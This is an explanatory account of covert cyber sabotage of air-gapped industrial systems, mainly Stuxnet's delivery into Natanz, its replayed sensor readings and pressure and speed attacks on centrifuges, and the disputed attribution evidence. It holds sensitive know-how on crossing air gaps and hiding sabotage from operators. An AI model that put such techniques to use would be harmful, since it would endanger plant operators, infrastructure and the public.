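# Covert cyber sabotage of air-gapped industrial and compute systems

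## Air gaps, industrial controllers and how isolated systems are still reached

Covert cyber sabotage uses malicious code to damage or delay something while leading the victim to blame accident, error or bad luck. Its best-known target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose operators kept the control computers off the internet. Stuxnet, a worm (malicious code that copies itself from machine to machine), reached those computers anyway. *Fully Operational* (Zetter, 2025), a journalist's testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, dates the first infection to late 2007 and the discovery to 2010. For most of that time, Iranian engineers struggled with failing centrifuges without knowing that anyone was causing the failures. Another piece of malware, fast16, falsified the results of nuclear weapons simulations. These cases also matter for artificial intelligence, because developers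 can isolate the computers on which they train their models, and some strategists expect rival states to try to sabotage those computers.

### What counts as an air gap

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for the engineers who write internet standards, defines it by two conditions: the systems have no physical connection, and any data transfer between them is done manually, under human control. Its example is a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. Most of this subject concerns such manual transfers, which remain possible across an air gap.

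Read literally, the condition about physical connections would allow a radio link. The message *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) records an industry working group debating whether to add "or wirelessly" for that reason.

Commercial usage is much looser. TechTarget's *air gapping* applies the term to a machine that is only on a different network from its neighbours, perhaps in the same rack, and to "logical" air gaps, in which encryption and access rules separate systems on the same network. IBM's *What is an air gap?* adds a "cloud" air gap, but says that the logical and cloud kinds are less secure than physical disconnection. Neither is an air gap in the strict sense. Software enforces the rules of a logical separation, so an attacker who finds a mistake in the rules or takes over the software can send traffic across without anyone physically carrying data.

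Partial separation is also normal in industry. The 2023 guide to industrial security from NIST, the US standards institute, advises plants to keep the control network apart from the office network, but accepts that cost and business needs often require some connection between them. Managers want to see production figures, for example, and vendors want to diagnose faults remotely. Plants therefore put firewalls (devices that pass only approved traffic) or one-way gateways at the boundary. These can be good defences, and a plant that has them may describe its control network as isolated in good faith, but attacking it is a different problem from attacking a plant with no connection at all.

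### From the sensor to the operator's screen

An industrial control system consists of the computers, controllers and sensors that run a physical process. In a water tank that has to stay half full, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with the target level in its program and opens or closes a valve. The sensor then measures the new level, and the loop repeats. According to NIST, cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, so in many plants no human could do the job by hand.

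Operators watch the process on a screen and can change its target values there. Engineers write the PLC's program on an engineering workstation, which is an ordinary computer, and load it into the controller from there.

The operator in the control room usually can't see the tank. The screen shows a level reading that has passed through the PLC, which also moves the valve. Someone who rewrites the PLC's program can therefore drain the tank while the screen still shows it as half full. NIST lists false information sent to operators among the incidents that plants should expect, and says its purpose could be to disguise an unauthorised change or to provoke operators into taking a harmful action.

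The engineering workstation has a similar weakness. An engineer who suspects the controller will use the workstation to view the controller's program, and an attacker who has altered the workstation can hide any added code. Zetter describes how Stuxnet hid its code this way and reinserted it when engineers loaded a clean program onto the controller. Engineers could not reliably check or replace the program because they did both through the compromised workstation.

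Forging readings only works where operators have no source of data besides the PLC and the workstation. A mechanical gauge on the tank would reveal the deception, and a separate safety system with its own sensors might too. NIST notes that designers historically kept safety systems physically apart from the rest of the controls, but that some newer products let the two communicate. False readings also hide the cause of physical damage far better than the damage itself. The Natanz engineers knew they had trouble with their centrifuges but couldn't find out why.

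### What an isolated site still takes in

No working plant or research computer is sealed, because software needs corrections, equipment wears out, and staff have to bring in new files and take results away. NIST puts the typical life of industrial control components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and adds that sometimes only a single vendor can service them. Plants also apply security fixes late because each one requires testing and a planned shutdown, and some run operating systems that the maker no longer fixes. An old flaw may remain behind an air gap for years because everyone trusts the gap to protect the system.

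The most familiar way to reach an isolated system is through a removable drive. When an employee plugs a USB stick into an office computer and then into an isolated one, the stick can carry malware between them without the employee knowing.

Contractors' computers work in much the same way, except that a maintenance engineer's laptop may connect directly to the equipment and then move on to another customer. *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017), a study of nuclear security, reports that contractors carried Stuxnet out of Natanz to other clients on their laptops. A contractor's laptop could also carry malware into an isolated site.

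An attacker can reach an isolated system through its suppliers by altering a device or an update at its source and letting the customer install it. IT Brew's *Experts urge action on OT as key partnerships face expiration* (2025) reports that a US national laboratory found Chinese surveillance cameras built unnoticed into American infrastructure systems in 2022. The article does not claim that those systems had air gaps or that the cameras did any harm, so it supports only the conclusion that owners don't always know what is inside the equipment they buy. Van Dine points out that nuclear sites tend to buy standard equipment from the same few vendors, which would make one compromised supplier useful against many of them.

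Insiders can also reach isolated systems. Shirey defines an inside attack as one by someone who is authorized to use a system but uses it in a way that whoever granted the authorization did not approve. This covers an employee recruited by a foreign service, but not one who unknowingly carries in an infected drive. The two cases call for different precautions, because vetting does little to prevent honest mistakes, and drive scanning hardly hinders someone who is allowed to install software.

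Finally, the air gap may not exist. NIST describes remote industrial sites that keep their own line for diagnosis and repair, often a dial-up modem separate from the main network. Staff could easily forget that such a line exists. It is hard to say how often supposedly isolated plants have an outside connection. Zetter describes a 2013 scan in which a researcher found 30,000 systems that anyone on the internet could reach without a password, including two hydroelectric plants in New York, but the scan did not show how many of the owners believed their systems were air-gapped.

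Van Dine argues that air gaps gave Natanz and other nuclear sites a false sense of security, and cites malware at nuclear facilities in Germany and Japan as evidence that air gaps, firewalls and antivirus tools all fail. The argument is stronger than these examples. The German malware was designed to give outsiders remote access and to collect passwords, so on a machine with no outside connection it could not have received commands or sent the passwords out. Its discovery shows that code can get in, but not that the code could have done anything once there.

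### The four tasks of a covert operation

To sabotage an isolated system covertly, an attacker has to learn about the target, get in, produce the effect and hide the cause. The known cases differ considerably in which of these steps were hard.

Learning the target means finding out what equipment the site uses, how it normally behaves and what would disrupt it, and very little of this is computer knowledge. For Natanz, according to Zetter, it included the control software, the materials in the centrifuges and the behaviour of uranium gas, and the attackers built a makeshift set of centrifuges to test the attack.

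Malicious code must cross the gap by one of the routes above, then move from the machine it lands on to the one the attacker wants to sabotage. There the payload, the part of the code that does the damage rather than spreading it, takes effect. In a plant the payload acts on equipment, while in a research computer it may act on numbers. The victim then loses integrity, which is the assurance that nobody has altered the data, software or results without authorisation.

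To hide the cause, saboteurs must make the damage look ordinary as well as hide the code, which is why covert sabotage tends to be slow and irregular. The system must also have real failures that sabotage could be mistaken for, and most complex systems do. In 2009 a Washington metro train hit a stationary train that the sensors had failed to detect, and nine people died. Zetter cites the crash to show what an attack on train brakes could lead to, but adds that as far as anyone knows, no cyberattack caused it.

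These tasks conflict. A stronger effect is harder to pass off as bad luck. Code that spreads aggressively is more likely to cross the gap, but also more likely to reach the computer of someone who examines it, which is how Zetter explains the discovery of Stuxnet. Concealment also costs money. Van Dine judges that disguising the attack as mechanical trouble probably took the largest share of the investment in Stuxnet, and that attackers who don't mind discovery could do without most of it. I find no published budget behind that estimate, but the reasoning is sound enough, because a saboteur who only wants to break a machine can skip the forged readings, the waiting and much of the testing.

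### Code without contact

Much malware reports what it finds to its makers and receives instructions from them. An air gap cuts that connection. This hinders espionage, because stolen data has to get out again, but sabotage only requires getting the malware in, provided that its makers settle every decision beforehand and write it into the code.

Attackers who cannot send commands to an isolated system have to specify in advance how the program recognises its target, when it starts, how long it acts, when it stops and what it displays in the meantime. According to Zetter, Stuxnet's payload activated only where it found particular models and numbers of Siemens controllers and other equipment. It then repeatedly recorded normal operation, interfered for a limited time, restored normal operation and waited. No step required a message from outside. On other infected machines, the payload did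 nothing.

According to Van Dine, the early version of Stuxnet kept damaging centrifuges until the attackers decided that enough had broken and sent a stop command through a command system. Zetter's account, in which the stopping conditions were in the code, fits an isolated plant better because a message to Natanz would have had to cross the air gap just as the worm did. The accounts could both be partly right if the attackers had a channel for occasional updates but did not depend on it.

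Attackers who have no contact with their code after releasing it can't correct a mistake or call the code back, and they learn whether it worked only if news reaches them by some other path. If the plant changes its equipment, the attack may stop working. The control-systems expert Ralph Langner, whom Van Dine quotes, thought that almost any change of configuration would have disabled the early Stuxnet. Attackers therefore put much of their effort into learning about the target beforehand.

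### Sabotage, espionage and open attack

Shirey distinguishes an active attack, which tries to alter a system or affect its operation, from a passive attack, which tries only to get information from it. Sabotage is an active attack. A spy wants information but may have to alter a system slightly to get in.

Espionage and sabotage can look identical to the victim for a long time. Zetter notes that both may use the same tools to enter a network, study it and move through it, and that a spy who already has access can turn to sabotage by adding a few commands. The researchers who first examined Stuxnet took it for espionage. It searched each computer for Siemens control software, and they supposed that someone, probably China, wanted to copy factory designs. They discovered that it was meant for sabotage only when they worked through the payload. An intrusion that has only stolen data so far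 may therefore also be the first stage of a later sabotage operation.

The victim of covert sabotage doesn't know that anyone is behind the damage. By contrast, when an overt attack cuts the power and blanks the control screens, the operators know they are under attack even if they have no idea who is responsible. The victim of covert sabotage loses time both to the damage and to the search for a fault that isn't there, and has nobody to retaliate against.

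### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers can study only the covert operations that were discovered or that somebody disclosed, and these may not be representative of all such operations.

Code analysis is the best evidence of how malware works. Independent experts can examine the same file, check each other's reading and establish what the code would do on a given machine, but they can't tell from the file alone whether it ran there or how much it broke. Retellings also drift from the analysis. Zetter says the early version of Stuxnet recorded normal readings for 30 days before acting, while Van Dine, following Langner, says it recorded 21 seconds of readings and replayed them in a loop. The figures may describe different steps. The technical analyses are the better source for the exact number.

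Conclusions about authorship based on the style of the code deserve much less trust. Van Dine cites Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cyber security, who thought Stuxnet's restraint suggested the involvement of government lawyers. His impression is informed, but any careful state could have shown the same restraint.

Inspectors' records are better evidence of effect. Staff from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that monitors nuclear sites, could visit Natanz and had no part in the attack or in running the plant. But inspectors see only what the host country allows, and Van Dine describes how the agency's knowledge of the plant worsened as Iran withdrew access to centrifuge parts and assembled machines. Inspectors also can't tell from a count of missing centrifuges why they are missing. Iran had chosen a model that it could build in large numbers and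 expected many to break, so any estimate of sabotage damage depends on a guess about how many would have failed anyway.

Leaked documents can reveal plans and names that do not appear in any code. But whoever leaks them decides what to leave out, and they could be forged. They are most useful when a detail matches a fact that the leaker could not have found in public sources.

Public accounts of such operations depend on anonymous officials for the questions that interest people most: who ordered the attack, why, and who carried the malware in. These officials may know the answers, but they may also want credit for their agency or blame for another. Two newspaper reports that seem to confirm each other may rest on the same person. An official's word is reasonable support for a claim that physical or technical evidence already makes likely, but weak support for anything else. Analysts can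 show from Stuxnet's code that it copied itself through USB sticks, but the code doesn't show who carried the first one at Natanz.

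## Stuxnet: how it entered the Natanz enrichment plant

The makers of Stuxnet tried two ways of getting it into Natanz. Their early version depended on somebody bringing it to the right computer. The 2009 and 2010 versions spread by themselves, starting from Iranian engineering firms that probably had links to the plant. Researchers know much more about the later method because each copy of the worm kept a list of the computers it had passed through. For the early version, they have the code and newspaper reports that contradict each other about who carried it in.

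Natanz enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in tall, fragile centrifuges. At the time, the plant piped them together in groups of 164, called cascades, and controlled them with PLCs from the German company Siemens. Engineers program these PLCs with Siemens software for Windows called Step 7, so the worm first had to reach a computer with Step 7 on it.

### Preparation

The oldest dated trace of the operation is from 3 November 2005, when somebody registered an internet address for the worm's command servers. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the American antivirus company Symantec, lists four such addresses, hosted in the United States, Canada, France and Thailand. All four showed the same front page, for a supposed advertising agency named Media Suffix. The registration shows that preparations had begun by late 2005, but not how much of the code existed.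 Most of the dates inside the code fall around 2001, and the analysts consider them unreliable. The malware fast16, which the trade news site SecurityWeek describes as pre-Stuxnet, may already have been in use by late 2005.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, argues that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on a working cascade of the Iranian centrifuge model filled with real uranium gas, because changes in pressure and speed affect empty centrifuges quite differently. His reasoning makes it very likely that some such test took place, but the evidence for when and where is much weaker. SecAlerts' *Secret Dutch Mole Aided CIA and Mossad Stuxnet Cyber Attack on Iran*, which retells a 2019 Yahoo News report, describes a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006 and President George W. Bush's approval of the operation. The date, the place and Bush's approval all rest on unnamed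 intelligence sources.

### The version that somebody had to carry

On 15 November 2007 an unidentified person uploaded a file to a public service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products at once. No antivirus company understood what it was. Years later, Symantec's analysts recognised it as an early version of Stuxnet and named it Stuxnet 0.5, after a version number inside it. It is the oldest version anyone has analysed, though the analysts say there were others that nobody has recovered.

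Stuxnet 0.5 spread only through Step 7 project files, in which engineers keep the program and settings for a PLC. When someone plugged a USB stick into an infected computer, the code added itself to any project files on the stick. Infected files could also travel by email. The code infected another computer only when someone opened one of these files there in Step 7.

According to Langner, the attackers had to install the code themselves on a machine, most likely a portable engineering computer, or get an infected project file to someone who would open it, perhaps without knowing it was infected. The method was slow and needed access to the right people, but it was very discreet. Langner writes that the file looked like a legitimate or at worst pirated Siemens project, and that the only odd thing was the lack of a copyright notice.

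Stuxnet 0.5 could contact its command servers only to download new code. Infected computers on the same network also passed updates to each other, so one updated copy on a USB stick could update a whole isolated network. McDonald and colleagues found no finer control than this, which is evidence against the stop command that Van Dine describes. Langner adds that the makers could not switch off code already on a controller.

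Stuxnet's makers gave the early version two expiry dates. It stopped contacting its servers after 11 January 2009 and stopped infecting computers after 4 July 2009. The makers built its successor on 22 June 2009, twelve days before the second date. The sample from 2007 already contained the July date, so they may have been working to that deadline when they finished the new version.

### How the code recognised Natanz

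Stuxnet 0.5 first checked for a particular model of Siemens controller. It then read the labels that engineers assign to every valve and sensor in a Step 7 project. The labels had to follow a naming scheme that fits the cascade halls at Natanz and together describe cascades of the right size and arrangement. The code repeated the check whenever an engineer loaded a new program onto the controller.

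Even on a matching system, Stuxnet acted only after the plant had settled into steady operation, which could take about 30 days. This delay is probably the source of the 30 days in Zetter's testimony.

The labels would not match in a steelworks or a cement plant, so the payload stayed inactive there. The rest of the worm still copied itself, hid its files and looked for Siemens software, which sometimes caused trouble that people noticed.

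The labels are also the best evidence that the target was Natanz. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, considers only the later versions and leaves open whether the intended centrifuges were at Natanz or at Fordow, another Iranian enrichment site. But the later versions still contained the early payload, though it was switched off, and Langner calls that payload by far the best forensic evidence for identifying the target.

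### From the contractors towards the plant

The June 2009 version could infect any Windows computer, with or without Step 7. It spread over local networks and on USB sticks. It also attacked the system that sets the speed of the centrifuges, instead of closing valves, as the early version had.

Langner suggests that the delivery method may have changed because the attackers lost access to the computers of people allowed into the plant, or because other firms, which the attackers could not reach directly, installed the speed controls. He adds that a self-spreading worm could find secret nuclear sites that the attackers did not know about. McDonald and colleagues infer from the new version that the old one had not done everything its makers wanted. These explanations are compatible, but the analysts cannot confirm any of them from the code.

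The attackers had to release the worm close to the plant because it did not search the internet for random victims. They chose companies that supplied or installed industrial control systems. Zetter, in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from her 2014 book, thinks they probably picked firms with some connection to Natanz, whose employees would unknowingly carry the worm inside.

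Researchers could identify these firms because Stuxnet saved information about each computer it infected, including the time, the computer's name and the name of its network. Each copy of the worm therefore contained a record of its route back to the first infected computer. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* analysed 3,280 copies and traced about 12,000 infections to ten starting points in five organisations, all of which had a presence in Iran. Symantec did not name the organisations, but Kaspersky did after analysing more than 2,000 copies it had collected itself.

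| Version built | First infection | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2009 | 23 June 2009 | Foolad Technic |
| 22 June 2009 | 28 June 2009 | Behpajooh |
| 22 June 2009 | 7 July 2009 | Neda |
| 22 June 2009 | 7 or 19 July 2009 | Control-Gostar Jahed |
| 1 March 2010 | 23 March 2010 | Behpajooh |
| 14 April 2010 | 26 April 2010 | Foolad Technic |
| 14 April 2010 | 11 May 2010 | "Kala" (three computers) |
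| 14 April 2010 | 13 May 2010 | Behpajooh |

Some of these identifications are more certain than others. Behpajooh and Neda used their own names for their networks. The first victim's network was named ISIE, and Kaspersky considered the Iranian Society of Industrial Engineers before settling on Foolad Technic, an automation company in Isfahan. It identified Control-Gostar Jahed from the initials CGJ. "Kala" could refer to either of two organisations under sanctions. Kaspersky prefers Kalaye Electric, which had developed and tested Iran's centrifuges, mainly because it would have been an ideal place for the attackers to start. That is a reasonable guess about their thinking, but the records do not show which organisation it was.

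The dates are also inexact. Symantec dates the infection of Control-Gostar Jahed to 19 July 2009, while Kaspersky and Zetter date it to 7 July, the same day as Neda's. Symantec warns that time zones and badly set clocks could have distorted any of the times.

It is also unclear how the worm got into the companies. It reached Foolad Technic about twelve hours after its makers built it, and Kaspersky argues that this almost rules out a USB stick, which could hardly have travelled so fast. I find this argument weaker than it sounds, because a single wrong clock would make the twelve-hour figure unreliable, and an accomplice in Iran could have received the file over the internet and copied it onto a stick there. For "Kala", Symantec supposes that someone put the same infected stick into three computers. But two of the recorded times are only 17 seconds apart, so either the machines stood side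 by side, the clocks disagreed, or the explanation is wrong.

### Wider spread and discovery

The attackers probably could not know which laptop or USB stick would next go into the plant, so each new infection among the contractors raised both the chance that Stuxnet would reach the plant and the risk that it would be discovered.

Stuxnet was nearly exposed within weeks. On 22 July 2009 an engineer at Neda wrote on a Siemens user forum that all the computers at his company were producing the same error in a Step 7 file. He had noticed that the error appeared when files were transferred on USB sticks but not on CDs or DVDs, and he suspected a virus. He was right, but his colleagues' virus scans found nothing, and Zetter found no sign in the discussion that anyone solved the problem.

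In March 2010, the makers added more ways for the worm to spread. The new version used a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, unknown to Microsoft at the time, to start automatically from a USB stick. It also carried a driver (a program that works deep inside the operating system) whose digital signature, from the hardware company Realtek, made it look legitimate. Symantec believes the attackers stole the means to produce such signatures from two companies.

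This version infected Behpajooh on 23 March. A month later it spread from there to a network that Kaspersky identifies as belonging to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh had connections to dozens of other businesses. The worm spread to thousands of computers over the next two or three months, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. The March version accounts for 69 percent of the infections that Symantec traced.

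The added features can't fully explain the outbreak. The April version was almost identical and also started at Behpajooh, among other places, yet it spread far less. Either the March version happened to land in a more careless or better-connected part of the company, or the recovered copies give a distorted picture. In either case, the attackers could not predict how far a given release would spread.

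The new features made the worm easier to recognise. Stuxnet 0.5 had passed for an ordinary project file, but in Langner's view its successors behaved so strangely that even an inattentive virus researcher would look twice. In June 2010 the Belarusian security firm VirusBlokAda found the worm while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting. Its report of 17 June described the shortcut flaw, which the makers had begun using only three months earlier to help the worm spread. Other researchers then took several weeks to work out the worm's purpose. Symantec explained on 6 August how the worm hid code on industrial controllers.

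Symantec began monitoring traffic to the command servers on 20 July and had counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. This is an undercount because computers without an internet connection could not contact the servers. From 22 August, Symantec recorded no new infections in Iran, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers.

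Stuxnet could have spread around the world without ever having been at Natanz, because the infection chains that Symantec traced begin at the five organisations. A popular story holds instead that it escaped from the plant when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, which passed the worm to the laptop, and later released it onto the internet. Langner explains that this can't have happened, because the controller held only the payload, without the part that infects computers.

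Analysts disagree about whether the spread was a mistake. Kaspersky blames errors or design flaws and thinks the attackers lost control. Symantec thinks they may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the target. Langner thinks they expected the spread and watched it, since infected computers reported their names and addresses to the command servers. The code is consistent with a plan for limited spread. For example, a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection. But the attackers evidently misjudged what would happen once the worm reached a company as large as Mobarakeh Steel.

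The infection records are much weaker evidence that the worm reached Natanz. Neither Symantec nor Kaspersky reports a chain of infections that ends inside the plant, and Kaspersky says only that the route through the companies was "probably successful". Langner notes that nobody outside knows how many controllers the worm infected. Its arrival is inferred from the precise match between its code and the plant, and from the failing centrifuges there.

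### The reported Dutch insider

The early version needed someone to carry it into the plant. On 2 September 2019 Zetter, writing for Yahoo News, and Huib Modderkolk, of the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, reported, based on four intelligence sources, that a mole had helped get it in. According to The Times of Israel's summary of their report, *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*, the CIA and Mossad had asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help, and the AIVD recruited an Iranian engineer. The Dutch trade magazine Computable adds that he worked at the plant as a mechanic under cover of a sham company, and brought in the worm on a USB stick in September 2007. SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet* reports that he either plugged in the stick himself or infected the computer of an engineer at the plant.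 He had already supplied information that helped the makers fit the code to the plant.

In January 2024, after a two-year investigation by Modderkolk, de Volkskrant published a different account, summarised in SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*. It identified the saboteur as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked for a transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. According to this account, the AIVD recruited him in 2005, and he installed a water pump at Natanz that contained the malware. He may not have known what he was doing. Computable's report on the new account says the worm most probably did not come in on a USB stick after all.

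Both accounts say that in 2007 the AIVD used a technician who had a reason to be at the plant, but they disagree on his nationality and on what he brought. The 2024 account is presented as a correction of the earlier one, although the AIVD could have had more than one agent in Iran. In their summaries of the 2024 account, SecurityWeek says Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack, and Computable says two years after.

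Langner disputed the new account, saying that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". The early version needed a Windows computer with Step 7, and a pump is not one. A pump might come with a project file for its controller, and that file would have been an ideal carrier, but this is a guess, and de Volkskrant did not report it. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, would not confirm the pump account because the information was still classified.

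He had reportedly told one of the newspaper's sources that Stuxnet cost between one and two billion dollars to develop. Two experienced malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted the figure. Symantec had estimated much earlier that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, which would cost a tiny fraction of that. But this estimate leaves out testers, managers, spies and a set of working centrifuges, so the two figures may not cover the same things.

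Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) quotes a report in the newspaper De Telegraaf that the AIVD had run a secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry, and had recently recalled one of its agents. The report appeared before Stuxnet was discovered, so nobody could have invented it to fit the Stuxnet story. It makes a Dutch role considerably more believable, but it doesn't connect the agent to the worm. The agreement between September 2007 and the sample uploaded that November is weak evidence, because Symantec had published the upload date long before 2019 and any source could have known it.

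The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied the reports of Dutch involvement. In a 2019 debate in the Dutch House of Representatives, Minister Stef Blok said that the government does not comment publicly on its intelligence services' activities. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) says that, according to de Volkskrant, neither the cabinet at the time nor the responsible parliamentary committee knew that a Dutch national had planted the worm. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* disputes that the services acted on their own. The committee questioned ministers on 18 January 2024 and, according to the House of Representatives' *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten*, saw no reason to ask more. Its members may have heard a full explanation or a satisfactory denial, but the public can't tell which.

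The claim that the AIVD helped the attackers get access is fairly plausible, but there is no reliable account of how it did so. If the attackers lost an agent in 2008, as De Telegraaf's report suggests, that would also fit Langner's idea that they changed their delivery method because they had lost direct access.

### The attribution to the United States and Israel

Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The technical evidence supports only part of this attribution. Stuxnet's makers knew the plant in great detail and probably tested their code on working centrifuges with uranium gas, which Langner considers beyond the reach of criminals or terrorists. Together with the concentration of infections in Iran, this points to a state that wanted to hinder the Iranian nuclear programme, but several states wanted to do so.

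McDonald and colleagues also found that the early and later versions were built mainly from two separate code bases, which differed enough to suggest different developers. This would fit either a joint operation between countries or two teams in one country.

The names of the countries come from people who spoke to reporters. In June 2012, David Sanger of the New York Times used interviews with officials to describe a joint operation called Olympic Games. Langner estimates that there were perhaps five to ten of these officials, all high-ranking, and says they seemed eager to take credit. The 2019 sources also named the CIA and Mossad. The attribution is probably correct, because these reports fit the technical evidence well and no serious rival explanation has emerged. But the reports may share sources, and outsiders have very little evidence to check how the two countries divided the work.

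Neither government has officially confirmed that it made or released Stuxnet, and neither has confirmed the 2006 test, the AIVD's role or the cost. Hayden's refusal to discuss the water pump implies that the United States holds secret information about the delivery, but it could have obtained that information by spying on someone else's operation.

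## Stuxnet: what it did to the centrifuges and how much it delayed Iran

A gas centrifuge contains a tall tube, the rotor, that spins very fast. The uranium gas inside contains a heavier and a lighter kind of uranium. The spin pushes slightly more of the heavier kind to the wall, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in the lighter kind, which reactors and bombs need. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so Natanz connected them in cascades of 164. The centrifuges in each cascade were arranged in 15 stages, and each stage passed its enriched gas to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one.

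The plant used the IR-1, a centrifuge based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Iran never got it to run reliably. According to Langner, it delivered at best half of its theoretical output, probably because Iran kept the gas pressure low to protect the rotors. But Iran could build IR-1s faster than they broke, so it accepted constant losses and designed the plant to keep running despite them.

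Each centrifuge had valves that cut it off from the cascade when it began to vibrate, and staff could then replace it while the others kept running. Screens in the control room showed working centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey dots. Two grey dots are visible in an official photograph of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit, so apparently no one saw a need to hide them.

Isolating several centrifuges in one stage raised the pressure in that stage, and the centrifuges tolerate very little extra pressure. Iran therefore gave every stage a relief valve that released excess gas into a separate dump system. Stuxnet's makers attacked this protection system first. Langner thinks Iran could not have kept enrichment going without it.

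### The pressure attack

The early version of Stuxnet, which spread through infected project files, took over the PLCs of the protection system. Each PLC controlled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The code sat between the PLC's normal program and the plant's sensors and valves, and usually passed the signals on unchanged.

At the start of an attack, the code recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and then replayed them in a loop. The normal program kept running, but it received only the old readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and any software alarms depended on the same readings, so they indicated normal operation.

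Meanwhile, the code closed the valves at both ends of the cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, and the pressure rose in the centrifuges that were still connected. The relief valves should then have opened. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code prevented this by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the devices controlling the relief valves would read any pressure as normal.

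Higher pressure puts more stress on the rotors. If it rises far enough, the gas turns solid, which would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once. Stuxnet's makers apparently wanted to avoid this, because the code closely monitored the pressure and the condition of the centrifuges. Langner concludes that they wanted the rotors to break prematurely, though not necessarily during the attack. The operators would then have seen their already unreliable centrifuges fail somewhat more often.

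### The speed attack

The version released in June 2009 instead attacked the system that sets the speed of the rotors. Langner considers this attack about a tenth as complex as the pressure attack. The code first commanded the rotors to spin about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes. About a month later, it commanded them to slow almost to a standstill and then return to normal speed, which took 50 minutes in all.

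Excessive speed strains the rotor wall directly. Slowing down causes damage through vibration, because the IR-1 normally runs above certain critical speeds at which the rotor shakes, and the rotor may break each time it passes through one of them.

The rotors may not have reached the speeds the code commanded. In a preliminary assessment for the Institute for Science and International Security, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) point out that 15 minutes may have been too short for the rotors to reach the highest speed. They also think the rotors may have lost less than a fifth of their speed before the slowdown ended. The code therefore shows what the attackers intended, but not how many centrifuges would have broken.

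After the slowdown, Stuxnet returned the rotors to a speed that almost exactly matches the rated speed of the IR-1 centrifuge, which links the code closely to that model. Officials told Albright and colleagues that Iran ran its centrifuges a little slower than that to break fewer of them. If so, Stuxnet may have left them spinning slightly faster than the operators intended, even between attacks.

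During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the normal program on the small controllers that ran the motors. Any screen that displayed the speed took its figures from the controller's memory, where they stopped changing. The frozen figures looked right because a centrifuge normally runs at constant speed. Many accounts say that Stuxnet also replayed recorded readings during this attack. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, and says the method would not even have worked on these controllers.

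This method was easier to build and easier to detect. It stopped a controller's program for up to an hour, which an engineer could have noticed by examining the controller at the right moment. Staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down together if they had taken off their ear protection.

The speed attack switched off warnings from the motors' power supplies but left the protection system alone. When a rotor broke, the valves around it still closed, and when too many broke in one stage, the plant could still empty the whole cascade. The operators would have known that many centrifuges had failed at once, but not why.

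### Why the attackers chose slow wear

Stuxnet's makers could have used the pressure attack to destroy hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Langner argues that this would have gained them little. In the summer of 2010, Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve, so it could have replaced every machine in use. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. The engineers could also have found the cause of a sudden mass failure fairly easily, whereas gradual failures kept them looking for faults in their own design.

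In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), the political scientists Lindsay and Kello debated what Stuxnet had shown about cyber weapons. Lindsay gave a different reason for the attack's restraint. He thinks the planners feared that even Iran's weak defences would expose them. In his view, the operation could achieve nothing once discovered, so they had to limit the damage to what they could hide, which meant wearing the centrifuges down slowly.

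The 2009 version lends some support to Langner's view. Its makers took much less trouble to stay hidden, but they left the protection system working even though they already had the code to disable it. If fear of discovery had been their only reason for restraint, the less cautious version should have been the more destructive one. The evidence isn't decisive, because they may still have hoped to remain undetected for another year or two.

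### The missing centrifuges

The evidence of damage comes from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors counted the cascades at Natanz. Iran had grouped the cascades into modules, each with 18 cascades and a total of 2,952 centrifuges. Problems appeared in the second module, A26. In the table, "under vacuum" means that the centrifuges contained no uranium gas, though they were usually spinning.

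| IAEA report | Cascades enriching | Cascades under vacuum | Cascades disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | at most 1 | 11 |

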